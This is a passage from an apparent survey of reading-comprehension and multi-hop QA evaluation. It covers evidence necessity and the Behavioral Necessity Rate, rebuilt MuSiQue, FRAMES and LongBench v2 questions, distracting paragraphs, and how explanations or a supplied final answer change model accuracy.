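Fixed collections make failures easier to diagnose, but they are less realistic. Every document in BrowseComp-Plus was found by searching for material related to one of the questions, whereas most of the web is irrelevant to any given question. Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding millions of unrelated web pages, which made the collection almost a hundred times larger. Qwen3-32B still did better with the neural search program than with BM25, but the advantage shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. Both models in this test were weak and seldom searched more than twice, so it isn't clear that the result applies to stronger agents.

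Newer versions try to keep the collection controlled without building it around the questions. *CORE* (2026) uses two of them. BrowseComp-Wikipedia has 232 questions to answer from about 6 million Wikipedia articles. The other pairs questions from BrowseComp-Plus with ClimbMix, an independently assembled web collection of 400 billion tokens. It keeps a question only if software, a separate agent and human reviewers all confirm that ClimbMix contains the evidence for every hop. These checks establish that an agent could follow the intended path, but they don't rule out other ways to reach the answer.

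## Testing whether each piece of evidence is needed

*CORE*'s checks establish that the evidence for each question is sufficient to reach the answer. A piece of evidence is necessary if nobody could reach the answer without it. Benchmark makers usually mark sufficient evidence, but the second premise in the argument from score to ability requires evidence that is also necessary.

For example, the two paragraphs that MuSiQue marks for the question about who founded the distributor of *UHF* are together enough to answer it. If a third paragraph also mentioned that Orion Pictures distributed the film, the marked paragraph about *UHF* would no longer be necessary, although the marking would still be correct. *ERASER* (2019), an early collection of datasets with marked evidence, dealt with this by having people mark all the supporting text for some of its test questions, rather than just enough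 to answer them.

### Necessary in logic and necessary in practice

Suppose that only the marked paragraph links *UHF* to Orion. The paragraph is then what Tao and colleagues call conceptually necessary, because the remaining text doesn't connect the film to the founder. But a model that remembers the answer will still reply "Mike Medavoy" without it, so the paragraph isn't behaviorally necessary for that model. A paragraph can also be behaviorally necessary without being conceptually necessary, since a model may fail without it after overlooking another paragraph that states the same fact.

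Without running a model, researchers can estimate whether a piece of evidence is logically necessary. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) does this for 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations and asks for new translations. A program looks for words that a question requires and that appear in only one example. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. The program found at least one example with such a word in 46 puzzles.

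When Majmudar and Filatova deleted the example that the most questions depended on, three models from 2026 rarely abstained, although they had been instructed to do so if the text was insufficient. The models' average scores also fell only slightly, partly because one deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions and a model can sometimes work out a missing word from related forms. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that the test can't be used to distinguish such inference from memory.

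### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

Tao and colleagues measure necessity in practice with the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). They take the questions a model answers correctly with the full context, delete one piece of marked evidence, and ask again. They then restore that piece and delete the next.

Let *N* be the number of questions the model first answers correctly. For question *i*, let *hᵢ* be the number of pieces of evidence and *fᵢ* the number of deletions after which the model gets the question wrong. Then:

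BNR = (1/*N*) × Σ (*fᵢ* ÷ *hᵢ*), summed over those *N* questions

Suppose a model answers three questions correctly. It then fails after two of two deletions on the first question, one of two on the second, and one of four on the third. BNR is the average of the three failure rates, (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3, or 0.58. Pooling the deletions would give 4 out of 8, or 0.5, but a four-hop question would count twice as much as a two-hop question.

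A BNR of 50% could mean that half the questions need all their evidence and the other half need none, or that every question needs exactly half of its evidence. BNR also excludes questions that the model got wrong with the full context, so it means little without the accuracy on the full context.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 MuSiQue questions and 300 from each of four other benchmarks. Two of these, FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors, add false chains of facts to the context. The table gives the averages for the three models:

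| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, unrelated text deleted | Accuracy, one piece of evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

Correct answers stayed correct after nearly three quarters of the deletions on MuSiQue and about five in six on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. MuSiQue's filters may have made its evidence more necessary, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Each deletion removed a whole paragraph in MuSiQue but only the marked sentences from one article in the other two datasets, where the surrounding sentences could still have revealed the answer.

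The fourth column is a control. Deleting text could cause errors just by disrupting the context, so the researchers also deleted a similar amount of text that wasn't evidence. This barely changed accuracy on the first three benchmarks, but lowered it by about four points on FalseCoTQA. BNR doesn't subtract the control, so FalseCoTQA's 43.5% is probably a little too high.

FalseCoTQA was by far the hardest of the five benchmarks, but it had a lower BNR than Plausible Distractors, on which the models did as well as on MuSiQue. A benchmark can evidently be hard without requiring every piece of its evidence.

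### Why answers survive a deletion

A model may still answer correctly from memory, from other text that supports the answer, or by guessing. BNR doesn't separate these causes, but the MuSiQue figure gives some evidence about them.

The last piece of evidence in a chain normally contains the answer. If the models had always taken the answer from that paragraph, deleting it would always have made them fail. It accounts for half of the deletions for a two-hop question, a third for a three-hop question and a quarter for a four-hop question. For the mix of questions in the audit, these failures alone would give a BNR of about 41%. The actual BNR was 27.4%, so the models must often have answered correctly without the paragraph. Weak distractors can't explain that. Either the models remembered the answer or another paragraph mentioned it.

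Memory is a plausible cause. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got 25.0% exact match on MuSiQue questions without text, against 13.1% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. BNR can therefore fall as models learn more facts, even if the benchmark stays the same. *GRASP* (2026) reports that Gemini did surprisingly well on HotpotQA without text and much worse on MuSiQue, which may be another reason for HotpotQA's lower BNR. Tao and colleagues didn't run their three models without text, a simple test that would have shown how much of the survival was due to memory.

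Unmarked evidence can also affect the results of these tests. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models to judge claims such as "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" and cite the sentences they relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated this for several rounds. The models often kept giving a verdict when they should have said there wasn't enough information. Deng and colleagues mainly attribute this to the models' memory, but they also point out that fact-checking benchmarks usually mark enough evidence to settle a claim rather than all of it. Some of the later verdicts may have been supported by unmarked sentences.

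Deleting one piece of evidence at a time can miss needed evidence when the text contains duplicates. If two paragraphs both state that Orion distributed *UHF*, deleting either one changes nothing, so the test counts neither as needed, even if the model would fail without both. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) found this problem with models that choose among fixed options without writing anything first. They ranked the parts of each text by how much deleting each one changed the model's confidence. For four fine-tuned models, on 75% to 80% of questions, the top-ranked part was evidence that people had marked. A method based on the models' attention, which measures how strongly they draw on each part of the text, reached 85% to 90%. Deletion did worse when the text contained duplicate or unmarked evidence, or when the model didn't need the text.

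A model can also guess the right answer after a paragraph is removed. Without the paragraph about *UHF*, the context still describes Medavoy as a co-founder of a film company, and a model may pick him because no other paragraph names a founder. MuSiQue's unanswerable versions make this guess harder, because the paragraph about Medavoy also names Orion and would also have to be removed. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) found that four small models repeated only 18% to 22% of their correct answers when given the unanswerable contexts. The larger models in the audit repeated about three quarters of theirs after one paragraph was removed. Larger models remember more, but part of the difference probably comes from how much text each test removes.

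### What the model did with the evidence

A model may give the same answer after a piece of evidence is deleted even if it used that evidence when it was present. Lei and Liu deleted a sentence marked as evidence from a paragraph and, separately, an unmarked sentence of the same length. After each deletion, they looked at the probability the model gave to every possible first word (or piece of a word) of its answer.

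Lei and Liu compared the two deletions in cases where neither changed the answer. In 82.7% of these cases, deleting the marked sentence changed the pattern of likelihoods more than the other deletion did, compared with 50% expected by chance. The evidence had apparently influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer. They conclude that a sentence annotated as evidence supports the answer but may not be necessary for it.

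BNR measures whether a model can answer without a piece of evidence, but not how the model used evidence it needed. A model might fail without a paragraph because it had either combined that paragraph with another or copied the answer from it. Tao and colleagues state that BNR doesn't show whether a model used a hop internally.

### Rebuilding the questions

The audit was the first part of a larger project. Tao and colleagues went on to rebuild the 790 MuSiQue questions so that models would need all the evidence, using a method they call REALHOP. In their illustration, the reader has to find out where a manuscript by a man's son is on display. The method works as follows:

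1. **Invent names.** The man becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript *Winter Letters* and the museum the Harbor Museum. The relations stay the same, but a model can't remember the answer. CRiT-QA also replaces the answers along a chain, but REALHOP keeps the original passages as background and adds the new facts to them.
2. **Split some relations.** The text doesn't state directly that the museum displays *Winter Letters*. One sentence lists the manuscript under entry E7 of an exhibition catalogue, and another gives the Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. The reader needs both.
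3. **Add complete competing paths.** Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum. A reader who looks for any manuscript in any museum now finds two, and has to check who wrote each one.
4. **Place the sentences.** A language model writes the new facts into existing passages, and the researchers record where each one is.
5. **Check the result.** Software looks for missing facts and altered source text. A further review looks for unclear references and unintended right answers.

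The researchers didn't use the deletion results to choose which questions to keep. If they had, a high BNR would have been guaranteed. Human reviewers also checked 100 of the finished questions and accepted 98.

Average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while accuracy with the full context ranged from 68.5% to 83.5%. When the models got a rebuilt question wrong, they gave the exact answer at the end of a competing path about two thirds of the time. In the control, which deleted unrelated text, the models lost 7% to 10% of their correct answers, compared with 2% to 3% on the original questions. This was still far less than the 94% they lost when the evidence was missing.

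### Which changes made the evidence necessary

To find out which changes mattered, Tao and colleagues added them separately to 73 of the questions. They tried two kinds of competing path. A strict path goes wrong only at the step it is meant to test. For example, Evan's son might have translated another manuscript, which is on display elsewhere. A flexible path may also go wrong at a later step, such as when a museum stores a manuscript but doesn't display it.

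The table compares six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with the three from the audit:

| Version of the questions | Accuracy, earlier models | Accuracy, current models | BNR, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Rewritten evidence only | 58.8% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| With flexible paths | 34.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With strict paths | 25.3% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
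| With both | 19.5% | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Rewriting the evidence more than doubled BNR, but much of that increase comes from the invented names. A model can't come up with "Harbor Museum" once the passage containing that name is gone, so deleting the last piece of evidence should nearly always cause failure. For these 73 questions, those failures alone would give a BNR of about 41%. To reach 57.9%, the models needed to fail after only about 29% of the other deletions, so they could still skip most of the earlier steps.

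The competing paths largely closed that gap. By the same calculation, a BNR of 91.3% means that about 85% of deletions earlier in the chain caused failure. Removing the sentence about Evan's son now leaves two plausible manuscripts and no good basis for choosing the right one.

The full set of changes lowered the earlier models' accuracy by 46 points and the current models' by only 12. Most of the earlier models' losses came from the competing paths, so newer models are evidently much better at rejecting a path that is almost right. This doesn't show that the earlier models relied more on shortcuts, because they may have known which relation to look for and lost track of it among similar names. The earlier models answered too few of the rebuilt questions correctly for the researchers to estimate their BNR.

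### FRAMES

Tao and colleagues also rebuilt 81 questions from FRAMES. Current models answer the original versions almost perfectly when given the source articles. BNR was only 6.6% to 8.1% on the originals, compared with 88.9% to 89.9% on the rebuilt questions, where accuracy was between 68.4% and 86.0%.

The original FRAMES figures are the lowest in the study and the hardest to interpret. FRAMES has no marked steps, so a language model had to propose a chain for each question and quote a passage for each step. The researchers then deleted the quoted text from Wikipedia articles of up to 24,000 characters, but these articles often repeat important facts in other words. Many FRAMES questions are also about famous people, such as American presidents, whom models know well. A low BNR is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that the models couldn't have followed the chains.

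### LongBench v2

For LongBench v2, the researchers kept the long documents but replaced the questions. They invented a chain of facts for each of 216 documents, scattered its sentences and those of the competing paths through the text, and used the original question only as a guide to the type of task. Here are seven of the 16 models they tested:

| Model | Original, four options | Rebuilt, four options | Rebuilt, written answer |
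|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4% | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8% | 79.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 75.5% | 64.5% |
| Hy4 Preview | 64.4% | 52.8% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2% | 38.9% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 62.5% | 35.2% | 26.4% |

In the same four-option format, the gap between the best and worst of the 16 models grew from 13.9 points on the original questions to 59.2 on the rebuilt ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on the originals and second lowest on the rebuilt questions. BNR on the rebuilt questions was 96.5% to 98.1% for the three models from the audit, but it covers only the 27% to 41% of questions that they answered correctly in writing.

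Claude Opus 5 scored 24 points higher on the rebuilt questions than on the originals, so its errors on the originals probably don't come mainly from an inability to find and connect facts in long documents. Wrong or disputable reference answers are one possible explanation. In *LongBench v2* (2024), Bai, Tu and colleagues checked 70 of their questions and found 68 completely correct. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%, but even that would explain only a third of the questions Opus 5 missed.

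A more likely explanation is that the original questions test other abilities. Some require identifying the killer in a detective novel, and others require translating a language using only a vocabulary book. To answer the rebuilt questions, a model has to follow a chain of explicit statements to a name, and it can do that very well yet still misjudge a suspect's motive.

The weaker models' results support the same conclusion. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 72.2% of the originals although it was poor at following long chains, so most of the originals apparently don't require that skill. When Tao and colleagues deleted a random fifth of each document, the three audited models' scores fell by 1.4 to 2.3 points on the originals and by 11.4 to 23.8 points on the rebuilt questions with written answers. In a separate sample of 100 originals, only 8% to 13% of correct answers became wrong after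 such a deletion. About 20% would have if each answer had depended on a single place in the document. Models can apparently answer many of the originals from any of several passages, or by ruling out options.

Memorized knowledge seemed to help models little when LongBench v2 was new. Bai and colleagues found that models scored between 26% and 33% without the documents, compared with 25% for guessing. Those models are now two years old, and newer ones may have memorized more.

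### Invented facts and Tencent's own model

The rebuilt questions isolate one skill well because they are artificial. The names are new, every relation has a planned near miss, and the relevant sentences were written for the test and inserted into unrelated text. A model might learn to recognize these sentences by their style, which would leave it much less to read, though it would still have to choose between the right path and the competing ones. Real documents also contain repetition, contradictions and vague relations. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't cover everything people want to know.

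Because documents can repeat information, a low BNR isn't always a fault. Someone reading a company's reports would want a model to find the revenue figure even if one of the three pages that state it were missing. But each piece of evidence should be necessary when a test's score is meant to show that a model followed particular steps.

The lead researchers work at Tencent, which released Hy4 preview (Tencent, 2026) in August and has a commercial interest in how it ranks. Hy4 rose from tenth place on the original LongBench v2 questions to sixth when the rebuilt ones required written answers. But the formats differ, and when both sets had four answer options, Hy4 was tenth on each. None of the BNR figures involve Hy4.

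## Added passages, explanations and answers that lower performance

Researchers delete evidence to see whether a model needed it, and add text to test the fifth premise in the argument from score to ability, that a model will still answer correctly when the input changes but the right answer doesn't. Suppose a model answers a question correctly from ten paragraphs, then fails when researchers swap two irrelevant paragraphs for misleading ones that leave the right answer unchanged. The first result then made the model look more reliable at finding and connecting the facts than it is.

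Researchers add some texts to mislead a model and others, such as explanations and correct answers, to help it. Both kinds can lower performance. Some experiments measure the accuracy of a model's final answers and others the quality of its written reasoning, and one can fall without the other.

| What researchers add | What they measure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence or paragraph that resembles the question | Accuracy | Large falls for models up to about 2019, little or no change for later ones |
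| Paragraphs that form a complete false chain | Accuracy | Falls of 7 to 35 F1 points for models available in 2024 |
| Explanations in the prompt's worked examples | Accuracy | Rises or falls, depending on the model and the task |
| A finished solution with a wrong last line | Accuracy | Falls to near zero for some small models, hardly any change for a larger one |
| The correct answer | Quality of the written reasoning | Very small changes in both directions |

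### Sentences that resemble the question

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. One paragraph names John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence gave the jersey number of an invented quarterback, Jeff Dean, in an invented game called the Champ Bowl. A model that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Across 16 published models, average F1 fell from about 75 to 36. The added sentences shared words with the questions but didn't answer them, so the models evidently relied heavily on matching words.

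AddDoc, a 2019 method that adds altered copies of the answer paragraph, revealed the same behavior in a HotpotQA model but not in the general models that Bhuiya and colleagues tested in 2024.

Irrelevant text seems to do little harm to strong models. In Tao and colleagues' audit, deleting some of it from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue barely changed the accuracy of current models. It harms small models more, as in the birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models*. Longer input can even help, as Greenblatt found by giving Gemini 3 Pro a list of numbers.

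### Two paragraphs that complete a false chain

Bhuiya and colleagues suspected that AddDoc's fake paragraphs were too isolated to mislead a general model, because they didn't lead on to one another. Their own benchmark, Plausible Distractors, adds pairs of paragraphs that together answer a slightly different question:

1. **Split the question.** They start from HotpotQA questions that Tang and colleagues had already divided into two sub-questions.
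2. **Choose a detail.** A program identifies what each sub-question asks for, such as an arena, and leaves that alone. It then picks a descriptive word or name elsewhere in the sub-question.
3. **Change the detail.** RoBERTa suggests a different word that still fits the sentence. If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another of the same type.
4. **Write the false chain.** GPT-4 writes one paragraph that answers the altered first sub-question with an invented bridge entity, and another that leads from that entity to a wrong final answer.
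5. **Swap the paragraphs in.** The new paragraphs replace existing distractors, so the context still has ten paragraphs, two of which support the right answer.

One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. In the real paragraphs, the team played at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. The program changed "home" to "playoff". One fake paragraph puts the team's playoff games in the Maple Leaf Arena, and the other gives that arena's capacity as 4,500 spectators.

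A careful reader rejects the false chain because the question is about home games. But teams play some playoff games at home, so the fake paragraph could mean that the Maineiacs had two home arenas. The researchers made 679 altered examples, read 232 of them, and discarded 13 in which a fake paragraph contradicted the real ones, but checking for contradictions might not catch this kind of ambiguity.

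All the models they tested did worse with the false chains:

| Model | F1, original | F1, with false chains | Fall with two fake paragraphs | Fall with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 82.1 | 62.2 | 14.8 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 20.6 | 35.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 12.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 11.1 | 14.7 |
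| GPT-4, on 250 questions | | | 7.2 | 14.1 |

GPT-4's performance dropped the least, but chains of fake paragraphs that GPT-4 itself had written still misled it. One question was who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 Bally Midway driving game. GPT-4 correctly answered Adam Dawes when given only the original paragraphs. With the fake paragraphs added, it answered Jonathan Fields, the invented creator of a 2003 remake of a similar Atari game.

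To test whether the links between fake paragraphs lowered performance, Bhuiya and colleagues also mixed fake paragraphs from different chains, so that none led to another. Llama-2-13B lost 15.2 points with connected paragraphs and 7.0 with unconnected ones. The difference was smaller for Mixtral (21.1 against 17.0) and Llama-2-70B (15.6 against 12.8), and GPT-3.5 lost slightly more with the unconnected paragraphs. A complete chain usually lowered scores further, but for most of these models unconnected paragraphs were enough to cause most of the loss.

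Standard fixes helped little. When Llama-2-13B wrote several lines of reasoning and gave the most common answer, its performance fell by 16.2 points instead of 19.4. Adding an instruction designed to make models less sensitive to irrelevant text reduced the drop to 17.3 points for Llama-2-13B but increased it for Llama-2-70B.

The researchers' study gives only weak support for their conclusion that the fake paragraphs don't affect people. Five people averaged 70.6% on 49 questions, with four or five options per question and only the relevant sentences to read. The score rises to 84.6% if a question counts as correct when enough participants agreed on the right answer. Nobody answered the questions without the fake sentences, so the study can't show how many of the errors those sentences caused.

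Current models handle false chains much better. In Tao and colleagues' audit, three models from 2026 did about as well on Plausible Distractors as on MuSiQue, but much worse on the 2025 benchmark FalseCoTQA. The audit didn't include Plausible Distractors or FalseCoTQA without their false chains, so the scores don't show how much the chains lowered performance.

The rewritten versions of MuSiQue are better evidence. CRiT-QA's false chains lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only a few points, and earlier models lost about four times as many points as current ones when REALHOP added competing paths. False chains therefore still cause errors, but far fewer than in 2024.

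### Explanations in the worked examples

Researchers can add a rationale, a short explanation of why the answer is right, to each example in a few-shot prompt. The model usually imitates the format and writes its own rationale before answering the new question. This was one of the first ways to get a chain of thought from a model.

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested whether this improves answers about a given text. They used 250 questions from each of three tasks:

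- The synthetic task gives a list of short statements and a two-hop question. For instance, if Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, the answer to "Who hangs out with a student?" is Mary.
- Adversarial HotpotQA supplies the two supporting paragraphs and two of AddDoc's fakes. The researchers chose equal numbers of questions that one of the models, InstructGPT, had answered correctly and incorrectly.
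- E-SNLI gives two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

The table shows each model's accuracy without explanations, then with an explanation before each answer:

| Model | Synthetic | Adversarial HotpotQA | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 → 29.6 | 49.7 → 52.6 | 44.0 → 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 → 47.1 | 49.1 → 54.1 | 43.3 → 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 → 58.5 | 53.2 → 58.2 | 56.8 → 41.8 |
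| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 → 86.9 | 77.7 → 82.4 | 69.1 → 75.6 |

Of the four models, only text-davinci-002, the strongest, gained on every task. All four gained three to five points on HotpotQA, but their scores there varied about as much with the choice of examples in the prompt. InstructGPT lost 15 points on E-SNLI.

Ye and Durrett also tried putting each explanation after the answer. In that order, a model's own explanation can't change its answer, though the explanations in the examples still can. InstructGPT then scored 59.4 on E-SNLI, slightly better than without explanations. The explanations in the examples therefore didn't lower its score by themselves, and the 15-point loss probably came from the explanations it wrote before answering. Text-davinci-002 scored 81.1 on the synthetic task in this order, so more than half of its gain there didn't depend on reasoning before the answer.

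A model can also do worse because the examples' rationales are poorly chosen. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, tested this with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. These are some of their results with and without rationales written by people:

| Task | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 17.9% | 56.5% |
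| HotpotQA, question only (exact match) | 27.1% | 28.9% |
| BoolQ, question only | 71.3% | 74.2% |
| BoolQ, with the passage | 89.7% | 85.4% |
| E-SNLI | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| SST-2, judging whether a review is positive | 94.6% | 87.8% |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a driver with a US license can drive in Canada. Rationales raised PaLM's score by about three points when the model had to answer from memory, but lowered it by about four when the model had the passage. Writing a rationale may help a model recall a relevant fact. If the passage already states that fact, the extra sentences may only give the model more chances to make a mistake.

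To test the effect of wording, Wang and colleagues kept the examples the same and replaced one human rationale at a time with one written by PaLM. Accuracy varied substantially, and PaLM's rationales often worked better than the human ones. So if accuracy falls after adding one set of rationales, that is not good evidence that explanations in general harm performance on that task.

One remedy for the losses caused by rationales was to have PaLM produce 40 rationales and answers for each question and take the most common answer. On the question about the government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer, one rationale led to "Ambassador" and another to "Chief of Protocol". Shirley Temple held both positions, but the official answer is only "Chief of Protocol". Voting raised the BoolQ score to about 91% when PaLM was given the passage, just above the 89.7% without rationales.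 It didn't fully reverse the loss on SST-2. The comparison favors voting, since the model without rationales answered each question only once.

### Where written reasoning helps

These mixed results fit a wider pattern in which chain of thought helps mainly with symbols, mathematics and logic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, it raised the average only from 56.1 to 56.8.

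Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models and found that up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, came from items where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. They also found that chain of thought mainly helps models carry out a calculation or formal procedure once they have a plan. This suggests that, among reading tests, chain of thought should help more on DROP, where models have to count and subtract, than on CosmosQA, where they have to judge which explanation is most plausible.

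The small average for other tasks combines many kinds of task, and gains on some can cancel losses on others, so written reasoning may still help with multi-hop questions. In *Omanic*, for example, it added 22 points on four-hop questions when the models could already answer every sub-question.

The meta-analysis also excluded models fine-tuned to produce chains of thought. More recent results come from *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, in which Ling and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on two models from 2026, including GPT-5.4-nano, a small reasoning model. FLD and ProofWriter are logic tests, and the other two contain competition mathematics:

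| Test | GPT-5.4-nano, direct → with steps | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct → with steps |
|---|---|---|
| FLD | 66.1% → 77.0% | 74.8% → 87.5% |
| ProofWriter | 72.0% → 84.6% | 62.4% → 61.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 6.9% → 33.7% | 17.5% → 45.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.0% → 44.1% | 18.9% → 61.6% |

Written steps improved seven of the eight scores, most of them by more than ten points. The other score fell by 1.4 points, or seven questions out of 500.

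More steps don't always help. Ling and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-nano criticize and rewrite its solution ten times. On FLD, this raised the average number of steps from 15.7 to 29.9 and lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 62.5%, which is worse than answering directly. On OlympiadBench, the same procedure more than doubled the number of steps and raised accuracy from 44.1% to 55.1%.

Length alone can't explain both results. A model that keeps revising can correct a mistake or abandon a right answer, and which happens more often probably depends on how well it can judge its own work. Ling and colleagues got the highest score on FLD, 83.0%, with only 6.6 steps. They generated five solutions, discarded steps that had little in common with the others, and wrote a new solution from what remained. Producing this short solution took about 18 calls to the model.

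### A solution with the wrong last line

In the experiments on explanations, the model wrote its own reasoning before answering. Researchers can also give it a finished solution and ask for the final answer. They corrupt different steps in the solution to try to find out which ones the model relies on.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that such tests often find the step that states the answer and mistake it for the step that matters most in the reasoning. One experiment used 150 commonsense questions with short written answers, such as how someone would feel or what a fire would do. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, received each question with a worked solution:

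| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 82% |
| Solution with the next-to-last step corrupted | 83% |
| Solution with the last step deleted | 35% |
| Solution with a neutral sentence as the last step | 32% |
| Solution with the last step corrupted | 29% |
| Question alone | 9% |

Corrupting the last step lowered accuracy by 53 points, while corrupting the step before it had no measurable effect. Deleting the last step lowered accuracy by 47 points, so most of the drop from corrupting it came from removing the correct answer rather than adding a false one. The earlier steps alone still raised accuracy from 9% to 35%.

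A false answer lowers performance more when it is stated explicitly. In a separate test on the same questions, Garcia replaced the conclusion with a specific wrong answer, and the model repeated that answer 76% of the time.

Experiments on GSM8K separate the effect of the steps from that of the last line. Garcia combined correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong final answer, using 300 problems for each combination. These are Qwen 2.5-3B's scores:

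| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The last line of a supplied solution influenced the model's answer far more than the steps did. When the last line was correct, corrupting the steps lowered the score by only five points. Correct steps only partly protected the model from a wrong last line. The same model got 49% of 300 GSM8K problems right when it wrote its own solutions, so it might have done better working alone than reading correct steps with a wrong last line.

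The format also changes researchers' conclusions. Corrupting the last third of ordinary GSM8K solutions, which end by stating the answer, lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%. After Garcia removed the sentence that stated the answer, the same kind of corruption lowered it only from 96% to 92%. Someone who ran only the first test could easily conclude that the model does its most important reasoning at the end.

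Larger models are much less likely to follow a wrong last line. On the same 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen 2.5 repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time with 7 billion parameters, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model still answered 94% of the problems correctly. Size isn't the only factor, because Qwen3-14B repeated the wrong answer 48% of the time in a version with a more strongly worded ending. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, repeated the wrong answer 98% of the time, so training on reasoning gave it no obvious protection.

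A model that repeats the last line may not be making a mistake. Someone who pastes in a solution ending "The answer is 24" and asks for the final answer may just want that number extracted. Garcia accepts that the experiments can't rule this out. The experiments do show that this behavior doesn't come only from training models to follow instructions, since a 7-billion-parameter model without that training repeated the wrong answer even more often, 90% of the time. Garcia tested nothing larger than 32 billion parameters, and the trend suggests that the strongest current models would seldom be misled this way.

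### Supplying the correct answer

In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling and colleagues tested whether giving a model the correct answer would help it reason better, as it might if a wrong answer can override good reasoning. The model could then concentrate on finding sound steps to the answer. They did this before developing their method of combining several solutions.

The researchers gave four models 125 problems from each of four datasets, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without it. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and the older o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Accuracy would have meant little, because a model could copy the answer, so the researchers scored the written reasoning by combining four automatic measures from the ROSCOE collection. One measures how closely the steps stay with the source text, two measure how much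 of the source's information the steps cover, and one measures grammar. Each runs from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Change in the combined score when the model has the answer |
|---|---|
| CosmosQA | Rose by 0.004 to 0.009 for all four models |
| GSM8K | Fell by 0.003 to 0.010 for all four models |
| DROP | Fell by 0.002 for DeepSeek, no significant change for the others |
| E-SNLI | No significant change |

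The rise on CosmosQA probably comes from copying the correct option rather than from better reasoning. For this dataset, ROSCOE compares each step with a text that includes that option, so a model scores higher when it copies the option into its reasoning. Ling and colleagues explain the result this way.

The fall on GSM8K is also hard to interpret. It was statistically significant for every model, but it was at most 1% of the scale. The significance tests also treated four scores for the same piece of reasoning as independent, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is. One measure outside the combined score, which checks the model's reasoning for missing steps by comparing it with a reference solution, improved by 0.02 to 0.04 for all four models when they had the answer. Knowing the answer may have made the reasoning on GSM8K more complete while slightly lowering its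 scores for other qualities.

In a second test, the same models had to find errors inserted into mathematical solutions. Knowing the correct final answer should make this easier, since a solution that reaches a different answer must contain a mistake. The researchers ran 12 comparisons, one for each model on each of three groups of errors. Only one showed a significant change, a gain of 0.02 for DeepSeek on redundant and circular steps.

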